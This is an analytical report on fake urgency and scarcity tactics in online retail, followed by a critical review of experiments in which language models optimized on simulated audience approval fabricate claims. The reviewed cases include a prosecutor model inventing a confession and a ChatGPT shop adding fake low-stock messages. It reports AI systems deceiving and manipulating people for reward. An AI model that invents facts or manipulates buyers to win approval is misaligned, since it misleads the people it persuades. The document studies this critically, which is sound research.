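Suppose the Nightjar's product page shows a clock counting down from fifteen minutes, a note that only three machines remain, and a pop-up saying that Jane from Ohio has just bought one. These are factual claims about when the price will rise, how many machines the shop holds and what another customer did. A shopper can't check any of them against the rest of the page, and can test the clock only by waiting, which the countdown discourages.

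Researchers and regulators have caught many shops making false claims of scarcity or urgency. There is much less evidence on whether these claims raise sales, or whether shops adopted them because a test showed a gain.

### How the devices work

For an accurate timer, the shop's server stores the sale's fixed end time, the visitor's browser subtracts the current time from it, and the price goes up when the difference reaches zero. A false timer is not connected to the price. A few lines of code set the deadline to fifteen minutes after the page loads, so reloading the page restarts the clock. A slightly more elaborate version saves the deadline in the browser, so the clock keeps running after a reload and restarts only after it runs out.

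*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) found several variants in real shops. JustFab's site gave visitors 60 minutes to take up an offer that was still available afterwards. Mattress Firm ran a countdown timer above a "Flash Sale" in which most of the discounted products stayed the same from one day to the next.

Mathur and colleagues identified 17 false low-stock messages, whose numbers did not come from the shop's inventory. Sixteen lowered the number on a fixed, repeating schedule, and the other showed a random number each time the page loaded. Some shops also faked notices about other customers, either by showing a random number of people "currently viewing" a product or by repeating a stored message. The clothing site thredUP combined made-up names and places with an unchanging list of products, and always presented the products as just sold.

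Shops can get this code from other companies. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 companies that supplied notices about other customers, and found code from these suppliers on 1,066 of the shops in their study. Many of the suppliers also offered timers or stock messages. The code can display real data, so its presence doesn't prove that a message is false, but two suppliers openly advertised fakes. One, Boost, had a web page titled "Fake it till you make it", and the other promised that its plug-in would "create fake orders". Shopify, which hosts online shops, temporarily removed a plug-in made by Beeketing, the most common supplier, because it let shops enter invented sales.

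### How researchers show that a message is false

Mathur and colleagues had to visit pages repeatedly to check whether countdown timers were genuine, because a single screenshot can't show this. For some messages, they also had to examine the page's code.

The researchers started from a list of 361,102 popular websites, used a classifier to pick out the shops and kept the 19,455 that were in English. A crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically, found product pages on 11,286 of them. On each of 53,180 product pages, it tried to choose a size or color, add the product to the cart and go to the checkout, as a customer would. In a trial on 100 pages, it reached the checkout on 66.

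The crawl produced about 13 million pieces of text. Software removed duplicates and grouped similar wording into 10,277 clusters, and one researcher narrowed these to 1,768 that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers then coded a sample of 200 clusters, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

To test the timers, the researchers had the crawler revisit each site every four hours for five days. They joined the screenshots into videos and watched what happened when each timer reached zero. They called a timer deceptive if the same offer was still available after it restarted or ran out. For stock messages, they looked for numbers that changed between visits and worked out how the page produced them. For notices about other customers, they read the page's code.

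| Device | Messages found | Shown to be deceptive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timers | 393 | 157 | 40% |
| Low-stock messages | 632 | 17 | 2.7% |
| Notices about other customers | 313 | 29 | 9.3% |

The shares of 40% for timers and 2.7% for stock notices are probably minimums, and the gap between them doesn't mean that shops are much more honest about stock than about time. The researchers excluded every stock number that stayed the same between visits, so they would have missed a page that always claimed "Only 3 left". They also excluded notices that a shop's own server generated, because the code in the browser didn't reveal where the content came from. A timer with more than five days to run would not have reached zero while they were watching.

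Testing a countdown timer through repeated visits can also make a real deadline look fake. If a shop gave each visitor a separate deadline and honored it, a tester using a fresh browser for each visit would see the timer restart, although a returning customer would not.

Deceptive timers appeared on 140 sites, or 1.2% of the shops in the crawl. About 11% of the shops had at least one dark pattern, but that figure includes designs that were pushy without being false. Mathur and colleagues count any countdown to the end of a deal as a dark pattern, so the figure also includes the 236 timers that nobody showed to be deceptive.

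### What later checks found

The crawl used a list of shops from August 2018, so it is best treated as a baseline. European regulators have since run sweeps, which are coordinated checks in which national authorities examine shops at the same time. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) reports a sweep of 399 shops that found fake countdown timers on 42 of them, or 10.5%.

A more recent sweep looked at discounts during Black Friday and Cyber Monday. According to the European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026), 18% of the 314 traders used pressure selling, such as timers or claims that a product was running out. More than half of those cases, or at least 9% of all the traders checked, were misleading.

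These numbers don't establish a rise from about 1% to about 10%. The crawl covered shops worldwide and could miss a great deal, while the authorities may have chosen shops or product types they already suspected. The two sweeps aren't directly comparable either, because the later one combined timers with scarcity claims and took place during a sales season, when genuine deadlines are also more common. Both sweeps still found false urgency at a meaningful share of the shops they checked, years after the crawl.

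The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in Britain, reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors. Retail Gazette's *CMA zeroes in on Wayfair* reports that the CMA found possible breaches in 14 of them, and that misleading timers and hidden fees were among its main concerns.

### Emma Sleep and the cases that followed

The best-documented case concerns Emma Sleep, an online mattress seller. The CMA opened an investigation in November 2022. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the CMA believed that Emma's timers restarted when a visitor refreshed the page or the time ran out. The CMA (2026) later announced that Emma had admitted breaking consumer law with misleading timers, false "high demand" messages and discount claims. The High Court confirmed this in an order on May 22, 2026.

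Emma and the CMA describe the years in between differently. Emma Sleep (2026) says it began changing its urgency messages in December 2022, later removed its low-stock and high-demand alerts, and made its timers reflect genuine promotions. The CMA says on its case page, *Emma Group*, that the company would not give sufficient formal commitments, so it took the company to court in October 2024. Both accounts can be true, because a company can change its website without committing to keep the changes.

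Under the settlement, Emma could be in contempt of court if it breaks its promise. It must also give the CMA data on the timers and high-demand claims it showed from June to November 2026, according to the law firm Bristows.

The CMA brought that case under older powers, which required it to go to court. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company broke the law and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. In October 2026 it used these powers against two retailers, as a competition lawyer explains in Retail Times' *Why are online retailers being fined for unlawful sales tactics?* (2026). Wayfair was fined £4.8 million for advertising a "24-hour flash sale" on products that cost the same or less after the sale ended. Appliances Direct was fined £1.2 million for banners that presented discount codes as limited when the codes kept coming back for days.

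These fines make up about half of all those the CMA imposed between April and mid-October, which its head of consumer protection, Cochrane (2026), puts at more than £11.8 million in *Direct consumer enforcement*. The rest can't all be attributed to fake urgency, since the CMA also pursues other practices, such as hidden fees. SCL's *Wowcher to change practices and issue refunds after CMA investigation* (2024) reports that the deals site agreed to change how it promotes products and to pay £4 million in refunds. Those refunds can't all be attributed to fake urgency either, because the investigation covered Wowcher's online selling practices more broadly.

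EU law already forbids false claims that a product is running out. In November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the current directive on unfair commercial practices. It would explicitly ban fake messages such as "only 5 left" and allow fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес's *Онлайн-магазинам у ЄС хочуть заборонити тиснути на покупців фальшивим ажіотажем* (2026). The European Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to consider the proposal.

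### Whether urgency raises sales

The crawl and the sweeps recorded what shops displayed but collected no data on what customers bought. Mathur and colleagues cite earlier research linking perceived scarcity to higher spending, but leave measuring the effect of these designs on shoppers' behavior to future work.

A legal finding or admission that a timer broke the UK rules that applied to Emma doesn't show how many extra mattresses it sold. Under those rules, a practice is misleading only if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but that decision can be as small as clicking on a product description. A court can also judge the likely effect itself, without expert evidence.

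The judgment from the separate trial over Emma's "was/now" prices suggests why a shop would want a timer. In *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & ors*, the judge, Richards (2026), found that most people who want a new mattress can put off buying one, so a seller needs to give them some reason to act now. Richards concluded that this explained Emma's use of urgency messages, but made no finding on how well they worked.

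According to the judgment, Emma estimated that its net revenue for the quarter fell by 40% to 60% after it changed its pricing and promotions in January 2025. This estimate doesn't measure the effect of timers, because the changes concerned discounts and Emma had already stopped using unsubstantiated urgency messages in April 2023. Richards also described the link between the new pricing and the fall as a correlation.

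A shop could easily overestimate what a timer does. Between September 2023 and February 2024, for example, Emma offered its Hybrid mattress at full price about 93% of the time, but fewer than 4% of the units it sold went at that price. Nearly all the rest sold during short discount periods. If the page had shown a timer during those periods, anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the timer with sales that came from the lower price or from Black Friday.

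A convincing experiment would keep the price the same and randomly assign visitors to a page with no timer, an accurate timer, or a timer that runs out while the deal continues. It would also need to follow customers for some time, because a timer may only persuade people to buy today what they would have bought next week, and those sales would look like a gain in a short test. An earlier sale can still be a real gain for a seller like Emma, since a customer who waits may buy from a competitor. A short test could also miss returns, since Emma gives customers 200 nights to try a mattress and get their money back.

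Such an experiment might well find no difference between the true and the false timer at first, because a new visitor can't tell them apart. The false timer's advantage is that the shop can run it every day. Suppose a timer raises the Nightjar's sales by 4% while it is on the page. A shop that runs one only during a genuine sale, on three days out of thirty, gains an average of 0.4% over the month, assuming equal traffic each day. A shop that runs a false timer every day gains 4%, provided that the effect doesn't wear off. So δ, the advantage of the false version, could be zero in a side-by-side test and still be positive over a month.

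The effect of a fake countdown timer may well wear off, or even reverse. A shopper who returns the next day and sees the same fifteen minutes learns that the timer is fake, and may start to doubt the shop's other claims. This would have little effect on a system that optimizes for first-time purchases, because most of the people it measures have never seen the timer before.

### Did sales tests lead shops to use them?

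If shops adopted fake timers because tests showed that the timers increased sales, those shops would be a human-run example of the drift toward deception that this report is about. The evidence that they adopted timers for this reason is mostly indirect. Suppliers certainly promised more sales when they sold these tools. One supplier, Insider, advertised a sense of urgency as a way to "boost conversions", and three suppliers used notices about other customers on their own websites.

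Mathur and colleagues also found that dark patterns were more common on more popular sites. The correlation doesn't show whether this is because large shops run more tests and keep whatever sells, or because they have bigger marketing teams and more features of every kind.

Emma's internal documents come closest to showing a test. In March 2022, after the UK's advertising regulator ruled some of Emma's price comparisons misleading, a member of the company's UK team wrote that they were "testing different alternatives" and would keep looking for "the most aggressive solutions". But the email was about ways to offer discounts, such as bundles and private sales. The CMA argued that Emma's pricing strategy was meant to deceive customers. Richards declined to find this, partly because nobody had cross-examined Emma's witness, and said the documents could also fit a company trying to go as far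 as the law allowed.

Australia's consumer regulator penalized two retailers, James Lane and Vuly, for sales that continued past their end dates. Rijo (2026), in *ACCC fines James Lane and Vuly $59,400*, reports that James Lane had planned its extension in advance, so at least one of the false deadlines was deliberate rather than a result of drift. Still, these cases show that any system that assembles shop pages and keeps the versions that sell best could easily use ready-made false timers and stock counts. Language models can also add such devices when they write pages, as a later section describes.

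### When a deadline is fair

Retailers can reasonably argue that an accurate deadline helps buyers. If the Nightjar costs $45 until Sunday night and $60 afterwards, a shopper who doesn't know this may pay $15 more by waiting until Monday. Likewise, someone who needs the machine before a trip would want to know that the shop has two left and expects no more for a month. Richards makes a related point that presenting a discount as a special opportunity isn't necessarily deceptive when the deal really is good.

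Mathur and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether it is manipulative to show customers a clock counting down to the cutoff for free shipping. If the cutoff is real, the clock is accurate and useful, though it can still hurry someone into a purchase they haven't thought through.

An accurate message can also mislead. The UK rules in the Emma case covered any presentation likely to deceive the average consumer, even if the information was correct. Suppose the Nightjar's sale really ends at midnight, but an identical sale under another name starts one minute later. The countdown was accurate, but the shopper who hurried gained nothing. Emma's settlement bars limited-time sales when a substantially similar deal continues after the deadline.

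Vuly's timer restarted twice, and over that period its offer rose from "up to 30%" off to "up to 45%". Some customers who rushed to meet the first deadline may therefore have paid more than if they had waited.

Judging an urgency message means looking at what happens to a customer who waits, which makes false ones hard to catch automatically. Comparing an ad with its landing page won't help if both repeat the same false deadline, so the checker needs records of prices and stock over time. A message can also become false while the ad is running. The generated headline "Sale ends tonight" may be true when the model writes it but false the next morning if the platform keeps showing it because it sells.

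## Experiments that train language models on audience response

Researchers can test whether training a language model on audience response makes it less honest by counting the false claims in its text before and after the training. No such comparison is possible for online shops, because nobody measured how honest they were before they began testing what sells. In most of these experiments, other language models play the audience of customers, voters or jurors. The results show fairly clearly that rewarding persuasion can lead a model to invent more facts, but the evidence for sales copy is weaker than the most quoted figures suggest.

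### Training a model to win simulated sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For the sales task, they used 1,024 Amazon descriptions of electronics for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to write one paragraph that would encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

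The model wrote two pitches for each product. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty shoppers, who each read both pitches, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the two. Each shopper had a short biography. The published examples describe Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou trained the model on these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the pitch that most shoppers preferred and trained the model to imitate it, along with the reasoning the model had written beforehand. In text feedback, the model also learned to predict the shoppers' written thoughts.

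Both methods optimize only mildly. The model went through the training data once, and each winning pitch had beaten only one rival. If the trained model simply reproduced the mix of winning pitches, the share of pitches making a rare claim could at most double, for example from 2.3% to about 4.5%.

El and Zou measured deception by having GPT-4o judge each test pitch against the wording of Section 5 of the FTC Act. They also repeated the experiment with shoppers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The table gives the sales results. "Win rate gain" is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model scored in head-to-head contests with the untrained one.

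| Shoppers | Model | Method | Win rate gain | Misrepresentation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 0.1 | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 4.0 | 1.17% | 1.27% |
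| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 7.8 | 1.17% | 1.24% |
| Demographics | Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 8.8 | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 7.1 | 2.44% | 3.58% |

Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons, but usually only slightly. Llama's rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 flagged pitches to 27 out of 1,024, which El and Zou report as a 14% increase. Qwen's 57% increase was from about 9 flagged pitches to 15.

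Changes this small are hard to tell from noise. El and Zou ran the detector three times and averaged the results. In two of the runs, it flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after text feedback. The whole 14% increase comes from the other run, where the share rose from 1.76% to 2.73%. Scores also varied without training. Untrained Qwen scored 0.91% in one half of the experiment and 1.17% in the other, even though the kind of shopper shouldn't affect its score, because its instructions don't mention the shoppers.

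The last row of the table is the best evidence of a real effect. Llama's flagged pitches rose from about 25 to 37, and all three runs after training had more than any run before training. All eight comparisons showed an increase, which also suggests a small real rise, although they aren't fully independent because they share untrained models.

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a Garmin watch case made no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", which is close to puffery. After text feedback, it advertised "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description never mentions silicone. The case may well be silicone, but the claim is a fabrication because the model had no basis for it.

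The detector is a weak point. It matched human judgment on 18 of the 20 sales pitches that El and Zou checked, but 20 is too few to show how much it misses. If it missed misleading claims in just two of every hundred pitches, the true rate for untrained Llama would be nearly double the reported one. It was also poorly suited to sales copy, because it checked whether the text would recommend, justify or minimize unfair or deceptive conduct, rather than whether the product description supports each statement.

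### Did false claims win the sales?

In the sales task, the models that gained the most wins don't show the largest rise in misrepresentation, although they generally should if shoppers rewarded false claims. With the biographical shoppers, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by half while its win rate barely changed. With the demographic shoppers, Qwen won many more contests, but its misrepresentation hardly changed.

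The extra misrepresentation is also too small to explain Llama's success. After text feedback, Llama's win rate was 5.9 points higher, while the share of flagged pitches was 0.3 points higher. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a certain loss into a certain win, those pitches would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Unless the detector missed most of the misleading pitches, Llama improved mainly by writing more appealing copy that was not misleading.

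The increase in misrepresentation could also have come from fine-tuning itself, since training a small model on its own output might make it less factually accurate whichever drafts the researchers keep. El and Zou compared only trained and untrained models. Without a third model trained on randomly chosen pitches, their design can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the shoppers' choices. With the biographical shoppers, Qwen's misrepresentation increased but it gained almost no extra wins, as one would expect if fine-tuning alone were responsible.

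### The headline figures

In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning increased sales by 6.3% and misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Text feedback led to the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, with a 5.9% gain in win rate.

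The election figures come from two models trained with different methods. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama trained with text feedback, while the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric come from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures all come from one model and method, Qwen with text feedback.

Matching the numbers correctly changes the sales figures only slightly, to a 5.9-point gain in win rate and a 14.0% increase in misrepresentation. A bigger problem is that the gains are in percentage points, while the harms are relative increases from a low base. In percentage points, misrepresentation in the sales task rose by 0.3. "Sales" also overstates what was measured, because every simulated shopper had to pick one of two pitches for the same product.

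The most striking figure, 188.6% more disinformation on social media, depends heavily on the baseline. The detector for this task checked for numbers that weren't in the source article. In one of El and Zou's examples, a post raised the death toll of a bombing from the article's "at least 78" to 80. Qwen's disinformation rate rose from 1.66% before training to 4.79% after. In the repeat with demographic users, the trained model's rate was again 4.79%, but the untrained model's was 2.70%, so the increase was 77%.

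Llama's social media disinformation fell instead, from 7.78% to 6.64% with rejection fine-tuning and to 5.53% with text feedback, even though its posts won more contests. It also fell under both methods with the demographic users, though only slightly with text feedback. Training on audience approval can therefore make a model's posts more popular without making them less accurate. El and Zou say that disinformation depended on which audience they simulated, and that the increases in populism and sales misrepresentation were more robust.

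### What real people preferred

El and Zou also tested whether people prefer the same product descriptions as the simulated shoppers. They recruited participants online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw pairs of descriptions for about half of 49 products and said which would make them more likely to buy. The descriptions Llama wrote after training with text feedback won 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation.

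This is decent evidence that what persuades GPT-4o-mini also appeals to people, at least for short product descriptions. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies, because El and Zou treated the choices as independent even though each person made about 24 of them.

The test doesn't show that people prefer false claims. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, the detector would flag only one or two pitches in a set of 49, so nearly all the choices were between two pitches that it would have passed. Measuring δ, the advantage of a false claim, would have required pairs that differed only in whether they included a false claim such as "silicone".

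### A prosecutor rewarded only for belief

Wei and colleagues, who ran the mock trials described earlier, found a much larger effect with stronger optimization. They used cases that Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) built for *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* from 1674–1913 transcripts of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, and any evidence a prosecutor presents that isn't on the list is a fabrication. This makes fabrications much easier to count than in open-ended sales talk.

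The model playing the prosecutor argued for three rounds. After each round, a larger model playing the juror stated the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. The reward was the final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The reward did not depend on honesty, although the prosecutor had instructions to be honest about what it presented.

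Training ran for 100 steps on 1,121 cases. At each step the model learned from responses to its own latest arguments, which is the full feedback loop described earlier. The KL coefficient, which plays the role of β, was only 0.01. If a fabrication raised the juror's final belief by five percentage points, δ/β would be 5, and the ideal optimum would multiply the odds of fabricating by about 150. Training might not get that far in 100 steps, but the KL penalty would do little to prevent it.

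On 100 new cases with a stubborn juror, fabrications rose with training from about one per game to more than six. Both trained models moved the juror's belief by an average of 0.86, up from 0.49 for Qwen3-4B and 0.37 for Qwen3-8B before training. By the end of Qwen3-4B's training against a neutral juror, 73% of its games contained at least one fabrication, compared with nearly all of its games against a stubborn juror.

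The inventions were often blatant. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor model made up what sounded like a signed confession: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before such video existed.

The skeptical audience encouraged lying here, probably because its skepticism didn't extend to the evidence. The instructions told the stubborn juror to discount weak arguments and demand decisive proof, but also that any evidence the prosecutor revealed "is always true". Real evidence could persuade such a juror only so far, and invented evidence could go further. A model would have much less reason to invent facts for a shopper who distrusts the facts in ads as well as the enthusiasm.

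The comparison of tactics described earlier covered 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which Wei and colleagues class as misaligned. The strategies that correlated most strongly with the juror's final belief included false information, misrepresentation and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe. For example, one trained prosecutor said that the evidence "strongly pushes the probability of guilt to over 90%". Logical appeals and anchoring, which count as legitimate, also correlated with success, but the reward could not favor legitimate strategies over misaligned ones.

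Both trained models also fabricated substantially more in two tasks they had never trained on, and Qwen3-8B's count more than doubled. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house, using five features such as a garage or a quiet street. In the other, a nutritionist advises a patient on how to have more energy. The house-selling result matters most for advertising because it suggests that a model can learn to fabricate in one setting and then do so when selling something.

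The language model that played the juror also counted the fabrications. When human reviewers checked its counting in 30 games, they agreed with 95% of its verdicts (Cohen's kappa 0.81), but they had seen the verdicts before judging them. The 30 games also came only from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct, not from the models whose fabrications had multiplied. Counting errors seem unlikely to explain a rise from one fabrication to six, though the exact size of the increase is less certain than the fact that there was one.

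### Whether the model can recognize its own fabrications

When a model acting as prosecutor invents a confession, Wei and colleagues call it deception if the model can tell that the confession isn't in the evidence, and hallucination if it can't. To distinguish the two, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages of training (the start, the middle and the end) and asked the model at each stage whether the claims were true.

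They asked the models in two ways whether a claim was true. In the first, the model saw the case and the evidence list and judged the claim as an outsider. In the second, it was the prosecutor and saw the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, when the judge interrupted with a question that it had to answer truthfully. Claims from late in training were easier to recognize as false, which fits how blatant they had become. But for any given set of claims, models from later in training accepted more as true. All the models made more mistakes as prosecutor than as outsider.

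Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is not deliberate, and that training makes models worse at recognizing it. The second conclusion is less secure because every claim in this test was false, so a model that had only become more inclined to answer "true" would also have scored worse. Including real evidence in the test would have distinguished between these two explanations.

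The distinction matters little to a buyer or a regulator, since an ad can be deceptive whether or not its writer knew the claims were false. It matters more to a company that hopes to catch false claims by asking the ad-writing model to review its own copy. The model may be least reliable just after training has made it most persuasive, and asking it during a sales task may make its review even less reliable. Wei and colleagues also tried several remedies, which a later section compares.

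### Results that complicate the picture

The house and nutrition tasks come from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Language models in that study deceived in about 26% of their conversational turns even under ordinary instructions, so a model can deceive often before anyone optimizes it.

Abdulhai and colleagues also proposed measuring deception by its effect on the listener. Their score, belief misalignment, is how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth after the conversation than before it, divided by the number of things the speaker said. In principle it can detect an omission such as the Nightjar's monthly fee, because a reader who ends up believing there is no fee is further from the truth. On 60 conversations rated by 20 people, the score correlated with human judgments of deception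 at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of deceptive statements.

One of their training runs seems to contradict Wei and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to sell house viewings, rewarding it only for task success, and belief misalignment barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.44. But the average task reward fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so the run can't show what happens when optimization for sales succeeds.

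The closest large experiment with real people concerns politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models and measured how much their opinions changed. They trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict changes in belief, then used it to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates at each turn.

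With open models, this selection moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points. Training models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations, a method much like El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, had no reliable effect. Across the project, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the persuasion by saying that people respond to information. Models that made more checkable claims persuaded more, and selection by the reward model added about one such claim per conversation. A model pushed to supply more facts may run out of true ones. That would fit the example of the prosecutor who cited a surveillance video, and it could apply to an ad model working from a product page with little information. But the political conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while an ad has a few seconds and a few words,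 so it has less room for claims.

Williams and colleagues also trained chatbots on user feedback and found manipulation, which the section on vulnerable users covers.

### What simulated buyers leave out

El and Zou told each simulated shopper, "You will purchase one of them," but a real shopper can choose to buy neither. Suppose a bold Nightjar ad beats a careful one in 60% of head-to-head choices but makes half of all readers distrust the product and leave. The bold ad would win in the simulation even though it would lose the shop money.

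The simulated shopper also never receives the product, so it can't discover that the watch case isn't silicone, return it, write an angry review or remember the brand next time. El and Zou acknowledge part of this limitation, noting that real users have outside knowledge and may penalize fabrications.

The simulated shop that Liang and colleagues built, described earlier, shows how much the missing step can matter. The chatbot trained on instant ratings told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two of the products had it, when none did. After this training, the model also scored worse on general tests of truthfulness outside the shop.

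These gaps matter less when the aim is to predict what a click-driven ad system would do. A platform that rewards clicks or first purchases also ignores returns and disappointment, so a simulated shopper who never opens the box models that metric fairly well, even though it models real customers poorly.

Real shoppers also have something to lose when they choose a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), researchers offered people cash in place of the products they had picked. Those whom a chatbot had actively persuaded valued their choices at least as much as people who had chosen under less pressure. This rules out the possibility that they chose merely to be polite to the chatbot, though they gave these valuations before using the products. Researchers can't run the same test on GPT-4o-mini because it gives up nothing by choosing.

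Another difficulty is how simulated listeners change their minds. Cheng and colleagues point out that giving a model a persona may change its tone and preferences without making it weigh evidence as a person would. People often update too little. A simple model of this is

new belief = χ × old belief + (1 − χ) × belief that the evidence justifies,

where χ is between 0 and 1. If someone starts at 10%, the evidence justifies 60% and χ is 0.5, they end at 35%. Wei and colleagues' stubborn juror had instructions to behave in roughly this way, but after training the average belief in guilt was about 96%. Few stubborn people would be that certain after three speeches from one side.

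Belief coercion may have worked for a similar reason. The juror was a language model trained to follow instructions, and it had to reply with a number, so a speech that supplied the number may have influenced it in a way it wouldn't influence a person. Cheng and colleagues found that the choice of listener affects what a persuader learns. Small models trained against varied listeners later shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those trained only against perfectly rational ones. An ad model trained on one kind of simulated shopper could likewise learn tricks that work on that shopper and few others.

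El and Zou raise the related concern that a simulated audience may prefer text in its own style. They also argue that the simulation could become more realistic with time. If people leave their shopping to AI assistants, language models will be the actual audience for sales pitches. Whether false claims increase sales would then depend largely on whether the assistant can check them, which El and Zou's simulated shoppers could not do.

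## Deceptive copy and page designs from models that were only prompted

Optimization amplifies what a model already writes, so its effect depends on how often the model deceives when it is only asked for sales material. El and Zou's detector flagged at most about 2.4% of the sales pitches from models that had not been optimized. But when researchers asked models for parts of a shop page without mentioning sales, about half the results contained at least one design that the researchers classed as deceptive, although many of those classifications are debatable.

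### A shoe shop built with ChatGPT

For *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had 20 people with some programming knowledge use the free version of ChatGPT to build pages for an invented shoe shop. Ten made a product overview and ten made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT twice for changes that would help the shop sell more of its own shoe or get more sign-ups.

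These requests had to be neutral, so Krauß and colleagues excluded any session in which the participant mentioned a specific page element such as a button, asked for a specific change such as enlarging something, or used words like "force". They also excluded incomplete and badly formatted submissions. ChatGPT made the design choices in the 20 of 50 sessions that remained.

Six of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive pattern, usually a layout that made the shop's own shoe stand out. After two rounds of changes, all 20 pages had at least one pattern, with an average of five per page. The final pages included 11 limited-time messages, 11 testimonials or endorsements, seven low-stock notices and two countdown timers, none of which appeared in the first drafts. In one reply, ChatGPT suggested messages such as "Only a few left!" to "create a fear of missing out".

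The shop didn't exist, so ChatGPT had to invent any customer reviews and stock levels. A careful developer would replace them with real ones before publishing, but ChatGPT never warned participants that the invented ones could mislead customers. Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the morality of the result.

The study had no comparison group with two rounds of changes but no sales goal, so some of the increase may have come from pages getting longer and fuller with each revision. That seems unlikely to explain all of the fake urgency, since ChatGPT's stated reason for it was often to make customers act quickly.

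### An audit of 1,080 shop components

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for canceling a membership. Each request came in three versions. One stated no goal, one added nine business rules such as "Maximize conversion rate", and one added seven usability rules such as giving users clear feedback. Six attempts at each combination produced 1,080 components, which people with interaction design backgrounds labeled by hand.

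Overall, 55.8% of the components had at least one deceptive design, and 30.6% had two or more. The share with at least one was 52.5% with no stated goal and 68.3% with the business rules, a clear increase of 15.8 percentage points. It was 46.7% with the usability rules, but that 5.8-point drop from the share with no stated goal could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate of the four models, at 46.3%, and Gemini had the highest, at 60.7%.

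The type of component mattered much more than the model or the goal. All 72 banners advertising current deals contained a deceptive design, as did 95.8% of membership sign-up forms, 81.9% of cancellation forms and 81.9% of account creation forms. The rate was 6.9% for order tracking and 5.6% for search panels. The 55.8% average therefore depends heavily on which 15 components the researchers chose.

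The task may partly explain the result for banners. The instructions told the models to write the text for each component without general placeholders, but didn't tell them what the shop's deals were. The models had to invent any discount or end date, which made it hard to write an honest banner. The Nightjar's maker would normally supply the offer. The instructions also asked for components that closely resembled real shopping sites, so even the version with no stated goal encouraged the models to copy some of the dark patterns that real shops use.

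### What the coders counted as deceptive

Both studies used a published catalog that sorts dark patterns into five broad strategies. In Chen's audit, 63.2% of the 1,061 instances were interface interference, which means using the look or layout of a page to push people toward a choice. Social engineering, which covers urgency messages and attempts to make people feel guilt or loss, made up 14%.

The model most often used color to encourage action, for example with a bright red button (226 instances). Another 114 instances involved missing information, often a sign-up form with no privacy policy.

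A red "Buy now" button would be very unlikely to fail the FTC's deception test, because it wouldn't make a reasonable buyer believe anything false. A missing privacy policy is more serious, but these components were only parts of a page, and a finished site might have included the policy elsewhere. Product lists that show high ratings without the number of reviews are borderline, since a perfect score from two customers can mislead. Some cancellation forms, however, let members pause their membership but not cancel it, which almost anyone would call a dark pattern.

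A color can be harmless or manipulative depending on its purpose, so Chen and colleagues also had each model explain its design. A red button was more likely to count as deceptive if the model wrote that red would create urgency. Using these explanations is reasonable for studying how models approach design, but shoppers see the button without the explanation.

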